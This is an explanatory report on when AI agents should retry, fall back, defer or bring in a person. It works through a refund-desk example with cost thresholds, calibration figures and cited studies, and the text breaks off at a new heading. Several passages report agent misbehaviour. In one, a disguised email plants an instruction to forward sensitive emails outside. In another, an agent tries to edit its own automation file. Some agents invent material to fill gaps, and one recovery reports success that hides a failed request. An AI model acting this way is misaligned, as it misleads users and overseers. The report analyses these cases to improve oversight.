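# When an AI system should retry, fall back, defer or bring in a person

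## The four responses and a running example

A runtime control is a rule that changes what an AI system does while it is handling a case, whereas training changes the system before the case arrives. Runtime controls are useful because a trained model normally answers whatever it receives, even an input quite unlike its training data (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*). A system that also takes actions can go wrong in more ways. For example, a payment service may be down, or a database may hold no record of an order.

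When an AI system fails on a case or is unsure about it, there are four broad responses. The system can repeat the attempt (a retry), switch to another method (a fallback) or leave the case undecided for now (a deferral). The fourth response is for a person to approve, correct or take over the work (human intervention).

The ideas come from three older fields. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers, which keep working after a part has failed, developed ways to detect an error and recover from it. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978) aimed such methods at mistakes in software design as well as hardware failures. Pattern recognition, the sorting of inputs such as printed characters into classes, contributed the reject option, which lets a classifier give no answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957, and Chow's *On optimum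 recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out how error and rejection rates depend on each other. The person's role comes from research on how people supervise automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, including models of a human who supervises a partly autonomous machine.

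### The refund example

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent, a program that runs on a language model and can take actions as well as write text, to decide refund requests. A customer asks for her money back, and the agent recommends paying. That answer is 90% likely to be right. A wrong refund costs the shop $80, and having a person review the case costs $4. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The example leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing a refund because the agent recommends paying.

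Apart from paying at once, the agent can run the request again from the start, ask the customer for a receipt, give store credit by a fixed rule, or send the case to a clerk. The fixed rule might be based on the price and date of the purchase, and it leaves nothing to the model's judgement. Which of these four options is worth doing depends on the expected cost of each. The options do not match the four responses one to one, because sending the case to a clerk involves both a deferral by the agent and an intervention by the clerk.

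| Response | What the response repeats or replaces | Who decides the case | When | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Repeats the attempt with the same method | The same system | At once, or after a short pause | The agent runs the request again |
| Fallback | Replaces the method | The substitute method | At once | A fixed rule gives store credit |
| Deferral | Replaces nothing yet; the case stays open | The same system with more information, or another decider | Later, or as soon as the other decider takes the case | The agent asks for a receipt or passes the case on |
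| Human intervention | Adds a person's judgement to the system's, or puts it in its place | The person, wholly or in part | Whenever the person steps in | The clerk approves, changes or takes over the refund |

### Where one response ends and the next begins

A retry repeats the method that has just failed or given a doubtful answer. The result can differ the second time because the first attempt may have hit a temporary fault, such as a brief overload of the payment service, which is likely to pass without any change to the request. It can also differ because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Sometimes the system adds feedback. If the order database returned the message "no such order number", the agent can read the message and look for the number again. This is still a retry, since the same agent is working in the same way on the same case. A short pause between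 attempts doesn't turn a retry into a deferral, because the system is waiting for a fault to pass and learns nothing new about the customer in the meantime.

With a fallback, a different method does the work. It is usually simpler and better understood than the original, and it may do a smaller job. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report written for NASA with flight-control programs in mind, describes an early formal version called the recovery block. A programmer writes a primary version of a routine, some alternates, and a single test that any of them must pass. If the primary version crashes, exceeds its time limit or fails the test, the computer restores the data to their state before that version ran and starts the next one. If the last alternate also fails, the block fails and the surrounding program has to recover. No version runs twice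 within a block, so in the terms used here a recovery block is a chain of fallbacks without retries.

The alternates need not achieve the same result. In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, a routine should add an item to a sequence. The first two versions try to do this by different means. A later one leaves the item out and issues a warning, and the last one produces an empty sequence and a warning that both sequence and item are lost. The rest of the program can still carry on, which is enough to pass the test. Giving store credit by a fixed rule is a similar fallback. The customer gets something and the case closes, though nobody has established whether the shop owed her the money. A safe stop is also a fallback. The system gives up the task and enters a state that does no further harm, as when a driverless car pulls over.

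When the system defers, it keeps the case open while it waits, asks for information or passes the case to another decider. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two conditions that put a model at risk of error on a particular case. The first is ambiguity, where the model has not captured how the facts relate to the right answer, sometimes because the facts it has are not enough to determine that answer. At a refund desk, for example, two requests about cash purchases may look identical to the agent although only one of the customers bought the item at the shop. A receipt would tell them apart, but more training on the same kind of records would not. The second condition is novelty, where the input is too unlike anything in the training data, such as a request about a type of product that the shop began to sell last week.

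Human intervention is what a person does with a case that the system is handling. The clerk may approve the payment, change the amount, or answer the customer herself. These are different jobs, because a clerk who approves payments starts from the agent's answer, while one who takes over a case may start from the customer's letter and never look at the agent's proposal.

Deferral and human intervention often occur together, but either can happen alone. An agent that asks for a receipt before deciding has deferred the case without anyone at the shop intervening. A supervisor who watches the payments go out and stops one has intervened in a case that the agent never deferred. Escalation means passing a case to a decider with more ability or authority, whether a person or a stronger model. Sending the refund request to a larger and more expensive language model would be escalation without human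 intervention.

### Two meanings of "defer"

In machine learning, to defer a decision usually means to pass the case to an expert. It need not mean postponing the decision, as it does in ordinary use. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, gave the name "learning to defer" to training a model that can either predict or output PASS, which leaves the decision to someone outside the model, such as a doctor or a judge. The more recent *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) keeps this sense and distinguishes deferral to one or several experts from selective prediction, in which a system declines to predict at a specified penalty.

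Writers on agent software can use "defer" in the opposite sense. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists six ways to interrupt an agent: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. In that paper, "defer" means holding an action until some condition is met, and "escalate" means sending it to a human. The list also includes runtime controls beyond the four responses. Narrowing removes some of the agent's permissions, and modifying changes the details of an action. The agent may then carry on with the case after either one.

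Related terms are used no more consistently. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), which concerns systems that rank, recommend or triage, notes that the "fallback" in learning to defer is usually a human expert. In the systems it studies, one that abstains often falls back to a default ranking or withholds an automated action. *Learning with Rejection* gives two examples of what abstaining may require, additional medical tests and the transfer of a caller to a customer representative. The tests postpone the diagnosis, while the transfer gives the caller's problem to someone else. An engineer who finds "case deferred" in a log would have to know whose vocabulary the log follows to tell whether the case is still waiting or a clerk has already closed it.

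In this report, deferral means the system's choice of which cases not to decide now, whatever happens to them next. Human intervention means what a person then does. The division is somewhat artificial when the agent sends a refund request to the clerk, since one directly follows the other, but the two can fail separately. The agent may send the wrong cases, or the clerk may mishandle a case that the agent was right to send. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides by itself. If the agent sends 15 of every 100 requests to the clerk and settles the rest, its coverage is 85%.

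### Checking an answer and undoing an action

A verifier is a check, by a program, a model or a person, on whether an output or an action is correct. At the refund desk, a program could confirm that the order exists and that the refund is no larger than the price, a second model could reread the customer's messages, or a clerk could look at the file. The test in a recovery block is also a verifier. Melliar-Smith says it need not prove that a result is fully correct, and the designer decides how strict to make it. His example is a routine that sorts a list of numbers. A complete test would confirm that the output is in order and contains exactly the numbers that went in. To save computing, his test checks only that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input. If the input were 1, 5, 3, a faulty routine that returned 2, 3, 4 would pass.

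Verifiers can also reject good work. In a recovery block, the designer can find these mistakes in a log of failed tests, but a wrong answer that passes is harder to find because it doesn't appear in the log.

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it gets 90% of cases right when it says it is 90% sure. Checking this takes a record of many cases, because the agent is either right or wrong in any single one. The refund example assumes that the agent's 90% is accurate in this sense. If the agent reported 90% but succeeded on only 70% of such requests, the right number to use would be 70%. Even good calibration doesn't guarantee that the confidence reports will help identify errors. An agent that is right on nine requests in ten and reports 90% for every one is perfectly calibrated, but someone reading its reports couldn't tell which request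 it got wrong.

An action is reversible if the system can undo it and leave things as they were. Inside a computer, this can be routine. A recovery block saves a variable's old value just before changing it and restores that value if the test fails. Once the program has accepted a block's results, however, it can reverse them only by undoing the larger block around that one. Melliar-Smith contrasts this with a proposal by Davies, in which a programmer supplies a routine that compensates for an error after the program has accepted the result. Outside the computer, compensation is often the only option. The shop can cancel store credit that the customer has not yet spent, but if it has e-mailed her a promise of a refund, it can only send another e-mail to correct the first.

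An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an order as "refunded" is idempotent. Paying the customer is not, since two payment instructions produce two payments unless the payment system catches the duplicate. Idempotence is different from reversibility. Permanently deleting a file is idempotent but irreversible, while adding store credit is reversible until the customer spends it but not idempotent, because adding it twice gives her double. Suppose the agent sends a payment instruction and loses its connection before it gets confirmation. It can't tell whether the payment went through, and if it sends the instruction again, it may pay her twice.

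## Working out what kind of failure has occurred

The right response to a failure depends on its cause, and different causes can look alike at first. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gives three examples in which an agent's call to an outside tool fails. If a data service returns HTTP 503, meaning it is temporarily unavailable, the same call may work a moment later. If an editing tool rejects a call because a required field is empty, the agent has to fill in the field. If a service returns HTTP 403 because the agent lacks an access token, repeating the call will not supply one. All three failures reach the agent as a short error message in the middle of a long conversation.

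Language models don't reliably act on such messages. When Woo and colleagues left a temporary error in the tool's reply, five of the six open models they measured repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. The researchers then added software that classified each error by type and gave the model instructions for what to do next. On one benchmark, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, whose 24 tasks mixed visible failures with silently corrupted data.

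### Seven kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | Signal | Response it first suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Transient fault | Overload message, rate limit, or no connection to the service | Retry after a pause |
| Lasting technical fault | The same error on every attempt, or a message that names a missing tool or an invalid value | Retry with a corrected call if the message names the mistake; otherwise a fallback to another tool or method |
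| Action whose outcome is unknown | No reply after the system has sent the action | Deferral, while the system looks up whether the action took effect |
| Wrong answer from the model | Often no error at all; sometimes a failed check or low confidence | Retry with the result of the check, or escalation |
| Missing information | No matching record, or a request with several possible meanings | Deferral, while the system searches or asks |
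| Request beyond the system's authority | Refused permission, or an amount above a set limit | Deferral to someone who has the authority |
| Hostile input | An email, document or tool result that contains orders for the agent | Safe stop, then human intervention |

The agent often can't tell from one message which row applies. An overloaded service and one that has closed for good may both fail to answer, and the agent can tell them apart only by trying again later. If the agent sends a payment and gets no reply, the failure belongs in the third row. Woo and colleagues also have a category for ambiguous errors, such as a missing file. Their software gives no advice in these cases because the agent may need to try another path, run another command or report to the user.

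Missing information is a common cause of failure. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as long-term personal assistants, attributed 30.2% of 1,936 classified failures, the largest category, to information that the agent did not obtain or assemble in time. Agents can also hide the problem by inventing material to fill the gap, and the result looks like an ordinary answer. This was a recurring pattern in more than 3,600 failure records behind *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help. A language model sorted these records, so the categories are only as reliable as its judgement.

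The reason the information is missing also matters. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) separates cases where an essential fact never reached the model from cases where the model overlooked a fact in its own history. Asking the customer for a receipt makes sense in the first case, but in the second she has already sent it. *AgentRx* (2026) distinguishes a user whose request is incomplete from one who wants something the agent has no tool for, such as listening to an audio file. Asking the user a question can fix an incomplete request but can't supply a missing tool, so the audio request belongs with the lasting technical faults.

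Agents can also assume they have less authority than they do. In *OptionWorld*, some agents treated a ban on committing to something as a ban on asking about it. A refund agent that isn't allowed to pay more than $100 can still look up the order and prepare the file for the clerk.

Hostile input may produce no error, because the agent succeeds at what the attacker wanted. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, describe a case where a disguised email planted an instruction in an agent's memory to forward all sensitive emails to an outside address. Retrying would be a poor response, since the agent would read the same instruction again.

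### Comparison with the SHIELDA taxonomy

SHIELDA is a framework for handling exceptions, the events that disrupt a program's normal course. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 55 studies to build it and identified 36 types of exception. They sort these into 12 groups by where in the agent's work each arises, such as its goal, its memory or a tool. They also record whether the exception belongs to reasoning and planning, to execution, or to both. The framework then matches the type to one of 48 handling patterns. Each pattern combines an immediate action, a choice between continuing, skipping and aborting, and a repair of any changed data.

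This list is more precise about where to look for a fault. For instance, it separates memory that an attacker has poisoned from memory that is merely out of date. The seven kinds in the table above group failures by what to do next, and the two schemes don't match exactly. SHIELDA's "tool invocation exception" covers a badly formed request, a tool that does not exist, and a valid call that gets no answer. SHIELDA pairs the whole type with retries at growing intervals, although waiting won't help if the tool doesn't exist. It has no separate type for an action whose outcome is unknown, though some of its patterns for timeouts include a step that undoes outside effects.

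The researchers' one case study shows how a first diagnosis can be wrong. They asked AutoPR, an agent that proposes software changes on GitHub, to add a reviewer to a proposal and to note in a file that it had requested a review. The agent planned to edit the file that controls its own automation, and GitHub blocked the edit because the agent lacked permission. The failure was first labelled a "protocol mismatch", a type meant for outside systems whose interface no longer fits the agent's requests. A retry would have failed the same way each time. The failure was relabelled as a faulty plan after the forbidden file was traced back through the logs to the agent's plan. With a new prompt that ruled out such edits, the agent produced a proposal that GitHub accepted.

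The refusal included the name of the missing permission, so anyone using the table above would have correctly classed the failure as a matter of authority at once. They would then have looked for someone with the permission. Tracing the error to its source was useful because it showed that the agent only needed a different plan. The evidence for the framework is still thin, because Zhou and colleagues wrote the prompt to provoke this failure and simulated the log-keeping component by reading the logs themselves.

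The recovery, which they count as a success, has a further problem. The agent created a text file that mentioned the reviewer and wrote in the other file that it had requested a review. The reviewer's account name was "nonexistent-user-for-testing-12345", so presumably nobody received the request. Yet the finished work contains no error message and indicates that everything went well.

### Signals that an answer may be wrong

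Software can detect some failures directly. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, uses explicit signals from the running program to detect timeouts and exceeded step limits, but it needs a model to identify reasoning errors from the record of the run. That model also has the benchmark's score, which shows that the run failed. A live system has no such score and must rely on partial evidence.

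| Signal | Access it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Program check | Output that a program can run or compare with records | Writing the check and running it |
| Stated confidence | The model's text | About one more line of output |
| Agreement among repeated samples | The model's text | Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one |
| Token probabilities | The probability the model gave to each piece of text, which a closed service may not release | Almost none |
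| Repeated states | A log of what the agent saw and did | A simple count, with no further call to a model |

Program checks work best where the output is a program. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey built around 120 core papers, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that a coding agent can run its work against tests. The part of the answer that the tests cover then no longer needs an estimate of uncertainty, but the rest remains unchecked. A check of the format alone would have passed two of the cases that Zhou and colleagues collected. In one, a search tool returned papers from 2024 when the request was for 2020. In the other, an upload service accepted an invalid address and returned a success code.

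A system can get a model's stated confidence simply by prompting for it. However, models tend to give high, round numbers, and the result changes with the wording of the question. Lin and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's reports can shift towards what the user seems to prefer. An agent's confidence can be too high on one question, such as whether it needs a tool, and too low on another, such as whether its final answer is correct, so a single correction can't fix both.

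Another approach is to run the model several times and see whether the answers agree. The answers should be compared by meaning, since "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer. Actions are harder to compare, because two differently written database queries may return the same result, and a query may return something different when it is run again an hour later.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the samples share a source of error. Suppose a refund is as likely to be right as wrong before any check, and a check gives the correct verdict 80% of the time. One favourable verdict makes the odds 4 to 1 that the refund is right. Three independent favourable verdicts make them 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If the three checks always make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 80%. Three samples from one model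 given the same misleading order record may be close to that case. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem among agents that communicate with each other, where one confident early error can spread until they all agree.

As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying these gives the probability of the exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true. A model may divide its probability among several ways of saying "Paris", so that each one looks uncertain. Long answers also score lower because they contain more tokens. If long answers are wrong more often, the score will seem to predict errors even when it predicts them no better than a word count would.

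Repeated states reveal a different problem, a run that has stopped making progress. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out its reasoning. In one simulated household task, Jev had to put a cool tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in uncooled, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. The paper's rule blocks the agent's third attempt at the same action in the same observed state, and a larger language model then chooses the next one or two actions. Counting actions alone would raise false alarms, because repeating an action can be sensible after something has changed. The description of the state also has to leave out the step number, which changes even when the agent is repeating itself.

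On 134 household tasks, Jev alone succeeded 77.6% of the time. With help from a larger model, it succeeded 98.6% of the time on average across seven larger models. About half of the gain didn't depend on the larger model, since Jev reached 88.8% when the rule only made it take its next-best action. The signal can come late. In cooking games with irreversible actions, the combined system finished about ten points below the larger models working alone, perhaps because Jev had sometimes spoiled the dish before it began to repeat itself. The signal also doesn't detect an agent that goes quickly to a wrong answer.

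### A calibration example

Suppose the shop checks its agent's calibration on 1,000 past refund decisions and finds that the agent used only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Actual success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points too high |
| 65% | 500 | 375 | 75% | 10 points too low |
| All cases | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | None on average |

Every score the agent gave was off by ten points, but the errors cancel out in the bottom row, where the average stated confidence and the success rate are both 80%. Judged by that row alone, the agent would look perfectly calibrated. The usual measure, expected calibration error, avoids this by averaging the size of the gap in each group, ignoring its direction and weighting each group by its number of cases. Here it is 10 points.

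The shop could correct the scores by reading 95% as 85% and 65% as 75%. This works as long as new cases resemble the old ones. The corrected scores would still be a weak guide to which refunds are wrong, because the two groups' actual success rates differ by only ten percentage points. Even with an accurate chance of failure, the shop would also need to know what each response requires and what it can still repair before deciding what to do.

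### Why confident steps do not make a reliable run

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of failing and any failure ruins the run, a 50-step run succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99^50) and a 100-step run about 37% of the time.

Small errors in the confidence scores grow in the same way. If the agent reports 99% confidence in each step but the true success rate is 97%, the chance of finishing 50 steps is about 22%, not 61%.

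Independence is the weaker assumption. Lin and colleagues show the difficulty with two steps that depend on one toss of a fair coin. If both succeed on heads, each step has a 50% chance and a reported confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each report is still perfectly calibrated, and the run never succeeds. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

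p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between them. With two 90% steps and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 85.5%, compared with 81% if they are independent.

With 50 steps that each fail 1% of the time, the range of possible run success rates is much wider. If all the failures fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% of runs succeed, but if no run has more than one failure, only 50% do. The shop can't tell from the step rates alone which case it has.

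Multiplying the steps' chances of success gives the exact chance that they all succeed, provided each number is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. A running agent has trouble supplying those numbers because it may not know that an earlier step went wrong. Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong customer's order, then reads the price, applies the refund rule and fills in the payment form correctly. It has good reason to be confident in each of the later steps, but the refund is still wrong. Those steps all rely on the wrong order and give the agent no new evidence of its mistake. The simple product is also wrong for agents that notice and repair their mistakes, because their runs can succeed even when a step fails.

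Overconfidence at single steps makes the product too high, while failures that tend to occur together make it too low. Lin and colleagues measured both effects. In short chains of questions, overconfidence had the larger effect, and the product overstated the chance of success. They found only weak evidence that errors in these chains were linked, and only in one of four conditions. The link was clearer in ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks on which Yu and colleagues tested Jev. In these tasks, an agent acts and sees the results over up to 50 steps. For both models tested, multiplying the actual success rates of the steps understated how often the agent completed them all.

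A better method is to have the agent estimate, as it works, how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues tested this with an open model released in 2024, which had to research 300 questions in at most six steps each. At each step the model estimated its chance of reaching the right final answer, which gave 954 estimates to compare with the outcomes. The model answered 65.7% of the questions correctly.

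At the first step, the model's estimates of the chance of success were on average 16.6 percentage points too low. This error steadily reversed, and by the sixth step the estimates were 32.0 points too high. These figures imply that the average estimate was about 49% at the first step and 45% at the sixth, but only 13% of the 15 runs that lasted six steps succeeded. Most runs ended after three steps, and those that went on longer tended to be in trouble. The model barely lowered its estimates to reflect this. Fifteen runs are too few to measure the final gap precisely, but the shift from too low to too high appeared in all 5,000 random resamplings of the data.

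A formula that used only the step number had a smaller calibration error than the model's own estimates, 0.046 against 0.125. The model's estimates were slightly better at ranking, placing a successful run above a failed one about 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the formula and 50% for guessing. Lin and colleagues caution that results from an older model on such short tasks are not evidence about the newest agents.

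They also tried to correct the estimates by fitting one adjustment to all the steps together. This reduced the overall error to 0.028, but the worst error for a single step number was still 0.260. As in the refund table, errors in opposite directions had cancelled out in the overall figure. A shop that wants to act on its agent's confidence partway through a case therefore has to check early and late steps separately, and keep track of how few cases the late figures are based on.

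## Comparing the responses by expected cost

Once the shop has a reliable figure for the agent's chance of being right, it can estimate the expected cost of each response and choose the cheapest. Expected cost is the average cost per case over many similar cases, so a 10% chance of losing $80 has an expected cost of $8. This average is a sensible guide for a shop that decides thousands of refunds, since the savings on most cases pay for the occasional loss, but it is a worse guide where a single mistake could ruin the business.

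### The threshold for passing a case on

Suppose at first that the shop has only two options, paying at once or sending the case to a clerk who never makes a mistake. Let p be the agent's chance of being right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Paying at once costs nothing if the agent is right and E if it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p)E. A review costs R either way. The review is therefore cheaper when

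R < (1 − p)E, or equivalently p < 1 − R/E.

For the refund, a review costs $4 and an error costs $80, so the threshold is 1 − 4/80, or 0.95. The shop should send the clerk any case where the agent is less than 95% likely to be right. At 90%, paying at once costs $8 on average, twice the price of a review. If a review cost $20, the threshold would fall to 75%, and the shop should pay the 90% case without a review.

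Thresholds of this kind go back to Chow's work on the reject option. The usual reference is his 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, though *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow (1957) with deriving the best rule for a fixed cost of abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives a modern version of Chow's rule, in which an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The system rejects a case if its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. With c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so the system answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Mistakes in the system's confidence therefore affect this decision only when they move a case across the threshold.

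Some organisations cannot estimate what a review or an error costs. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note that the two costs may also be in different units, and they analyse two alternatives. One is to set the highest acceptable error rate for the cases the system decides, and have it decide as many as possible within that limit. The other is to set the coverage, which is the share of cases the system decides, and minimise the number or cost of its errors. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system decides a case if its expected loss is below a cut-off. A random choice is needed, if at all, only for cases exactly at the cut-off.

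Suppose the clerk has time to review 15 of every 100 requests. The shop can send her the 15 on which the agent is most likely to be wrong, without estimating any costs, but that choice still implies a relative cost. If the agent is 92% likely to be right on the least doubtful of the 15, the shop is acting as though a review cost about 8% as much as an error. A manager who thinks that figure is badly wrong has a reason to hire another clerk or send this one fewer cases.

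### When the clerk can be wrong

Now suppose the clerk decides 2% of her cases wrongly. A review then costs $4 for her time plus 2% of $80 for her mistakes, or $5.60. If q is the reviewer's chance of being right, the shop should pass the case on when

R + (1 − q)E < (1 − p)E, or equivalently p < q − R/E.

If the clerk is right 98% of the time instead of always, the threshold falls from 95% to 0.98 − 0.05, or 93%. A refund that is 94% likely to be right was worth sending to an infallible clerk for $4, but now the shop should pay it without review. The threshold can't rise above the reviewer's own accuracy, however expensive errors become.

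*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this threshold for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one before finishing, so the formula also includes the cost of the small model's remaining work. If the refund agent needed another $0.40 of computing to reach its answer, the threshold would rise by 0.40/80, or half a percentage point, because handing over now would save that money. This simple formula ignores the chance that the next step will settle the doubt and make the handover unnecessary. Shaikh's full solution accounts for that chance by working backwards from the last step.

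Both thresholds assume p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. In the earlier calibration example, only 85% of the refunds the agent rated at 95% were right. With a threshold of 93%, the shop would pay all of those refunds immediately, at an expected cost of $12 each, although the clerk would have handled them for $5.60 each.

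### Pricing every option for the refund

The shop has more than two options, and it can compare them all the same way, by adding the expected loss from errors to each option's other costs. For simplicity, we assume that any wrong decision by the agent or the clerk costs $80, including refusing to pay a customer who deserves her money.

Running the request again costs $0.10 in computing. Suppose a rerun corrects 20% of the agent's wrong answers and makes 1% of its right answers wrong. Of 1,000 requests like this one, the agent initially gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The rerun corrects 20 and introduces 9 new errors, which leaves 89 wrong. The expected loss is 8.9% of $80, or $7.12, and adding the computing cost gives a total of $7.22. The shop saves $0.78 per case compared with paying at once.

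The fixed rule gives store credit to the wrong customer 15% of the time, so it is less accurate than the agent. But each mistake costs only $20, perhaps because the rule caps the amount, so the expected loss is $3.00. The shop adds $1.50 for the poorer service to customers who wanted cash, for a total of $4.50.

Asking for a receipt costs $1 in messages and delay. If it makes the agent 98% likely to be right, errors cost $1.60 on average, for a total of $2.60.

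| Response | Chance of error | Expected loss from errors | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 10% | $8.00 | None | $8.00 |
| Run the request again | 8.9% | $7.12 | $0.10 | $7.22 |
| Send the case to the clerk | 2% | $1.60 | $4.00 | $5.60 |
| Give store credit by a fixed rule | 15% | $3.00 | $1.50 | $4.50 |
| Ask for a receipt | 2% | $1.60 | $1.00 | $2.60 |

The shop should ask for a receipt. The costs of two other options would be hard to guess from their error rates. Store credit has the highest error rate in the table but the second-lowest cost. The clerk makes as few errors as the agent does with a receipt but costs $3 more per case.

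The cheaper the best alternative is, the more confident the agent must be before it pays at once. When the clerk was the only alternative, the threshold was 93%. If asking for a receipt always costs $2.60 in total, paying at once is cheaper only when (1 − p) × $80 is less than $2.60, which means p must be above 96.75%.

How far the shop can trust the ranking depends on its weakest estimates. Suppose some customers send unreadable receipts and the agent is right only 95% of the time after asking. Asking would then cost $5.00, and store credit would be cheaper. The rerun's small advantage is just as fragile. If it spoiled 3% of right answers instead of 1%, it would add 27 errors per 1,000 requests while removing 20, and the shop would be paying $0.10 to make matters worse. (A later section describes how to test for this before release.)

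### The same refund with a $2,000 error

Suppose a wrong decision by the agent or the clerk costs $2,000 and every other figure stays the same.

| Response | Total with an $80 error | Total with a $2,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | $8.00 | $200.00 |
| Run the request again | $7.22 | $178.10 |
| Send the case to the clerk | $5.60 | $44.00 |
| Give store credit by a fixed rule | $4.50 | $4.50 |
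| Ask for a receipt | $2.60 | $41.00 |

Store credit is now by far the cheapest option, because its mistakes still cost $20. It becomes cheaper than the receipt once a mistaken refund costs more than $175. A fallback that limits the damage becomes more attractive as the possible damage grows, even if it is crude and often wrong, provided the limit holds. If a mistaken credit still cost a quarter as much as a mistaken refund, as in the original example, it would now cost $500. The expected cost of store credit would then be $76.50, more than either the receipt or the clerk.

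In the original example, most of the clerk's cost was her time. Now $40 of the $44 comes from her mistakes, so a slower and more careful review might pay for itself. Suppose two clerks could examine the file for $20 and cut the error rate to 0.5%. With an $80 error, the expected cost would be $20.40, which is far too much. With a $2,000 error, it would be $30, less than either one clerk or a receipt.

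The rerun saves $21.90 in this version, compared with $0.78 before, but it is still a poor choice because other options cost a quarter as much or less. A shop that compared the rerun only with paying at once might adopt it without learning about those options.

### The thresholds that language models apply

The shop could instead let the agent choose whether to pay or send the case to the clerk. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models from four families make this kind of choice. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking or a lender approved a loan. Each prompt included a hint whose accuracy was known, for instance that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

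Every model escalated less as the accuracy of the hint rose, but some escalated much more readily than others. The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. It was over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. No accuracy can be that high, so the figure means only that these models escalated very readily. Neither size nor architecture predicted the threshold.

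These prompts didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds was a mistake in itself. But under the simple rule, a threshold of 53% makes sense if a review costs 47% as much as an error, and a threshold of 91% makes sense if it costs 9% as much. An agent that used a 53% threshold at the refund desk would pay a refund that was only 60% likely to be right, accepting an expected loss of $32 to avoid a $5.60 review.

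DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model behaved as if it were more accurate than it was. Averages hid much of the problem. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. If a model always overestimates its chance of being right by ten points and uses a threshold of 93%, it acts instead of escalating whenever its true chance is above 83%.

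Telling a model the costs helped most when the model was also allowed to reason. Researchers added a sentence saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They then counted how often each model chose the option with the lower expected cost.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
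| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B, because the model predicted better but also escalated less. Even with both changes, it made the choice with the higher expected cost about one time in five. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, while the others used 250, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

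Training worked much better, at least in these tests. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice every time in eleven of twelve combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the twelfth. It did equally well on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

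The 100% depended on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that. Its score fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested. Even that overstates its ability, because when an error costs 50 times as much as a review, almost any guess leads to the right choice. At a cost ratio of four, where the guess matters, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught the model to apply the threshold rule, which a shop could do with one line of code, but not to estimate p for the case at hand, which is the difficult part.

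### Why cases with equal risk can need different responses

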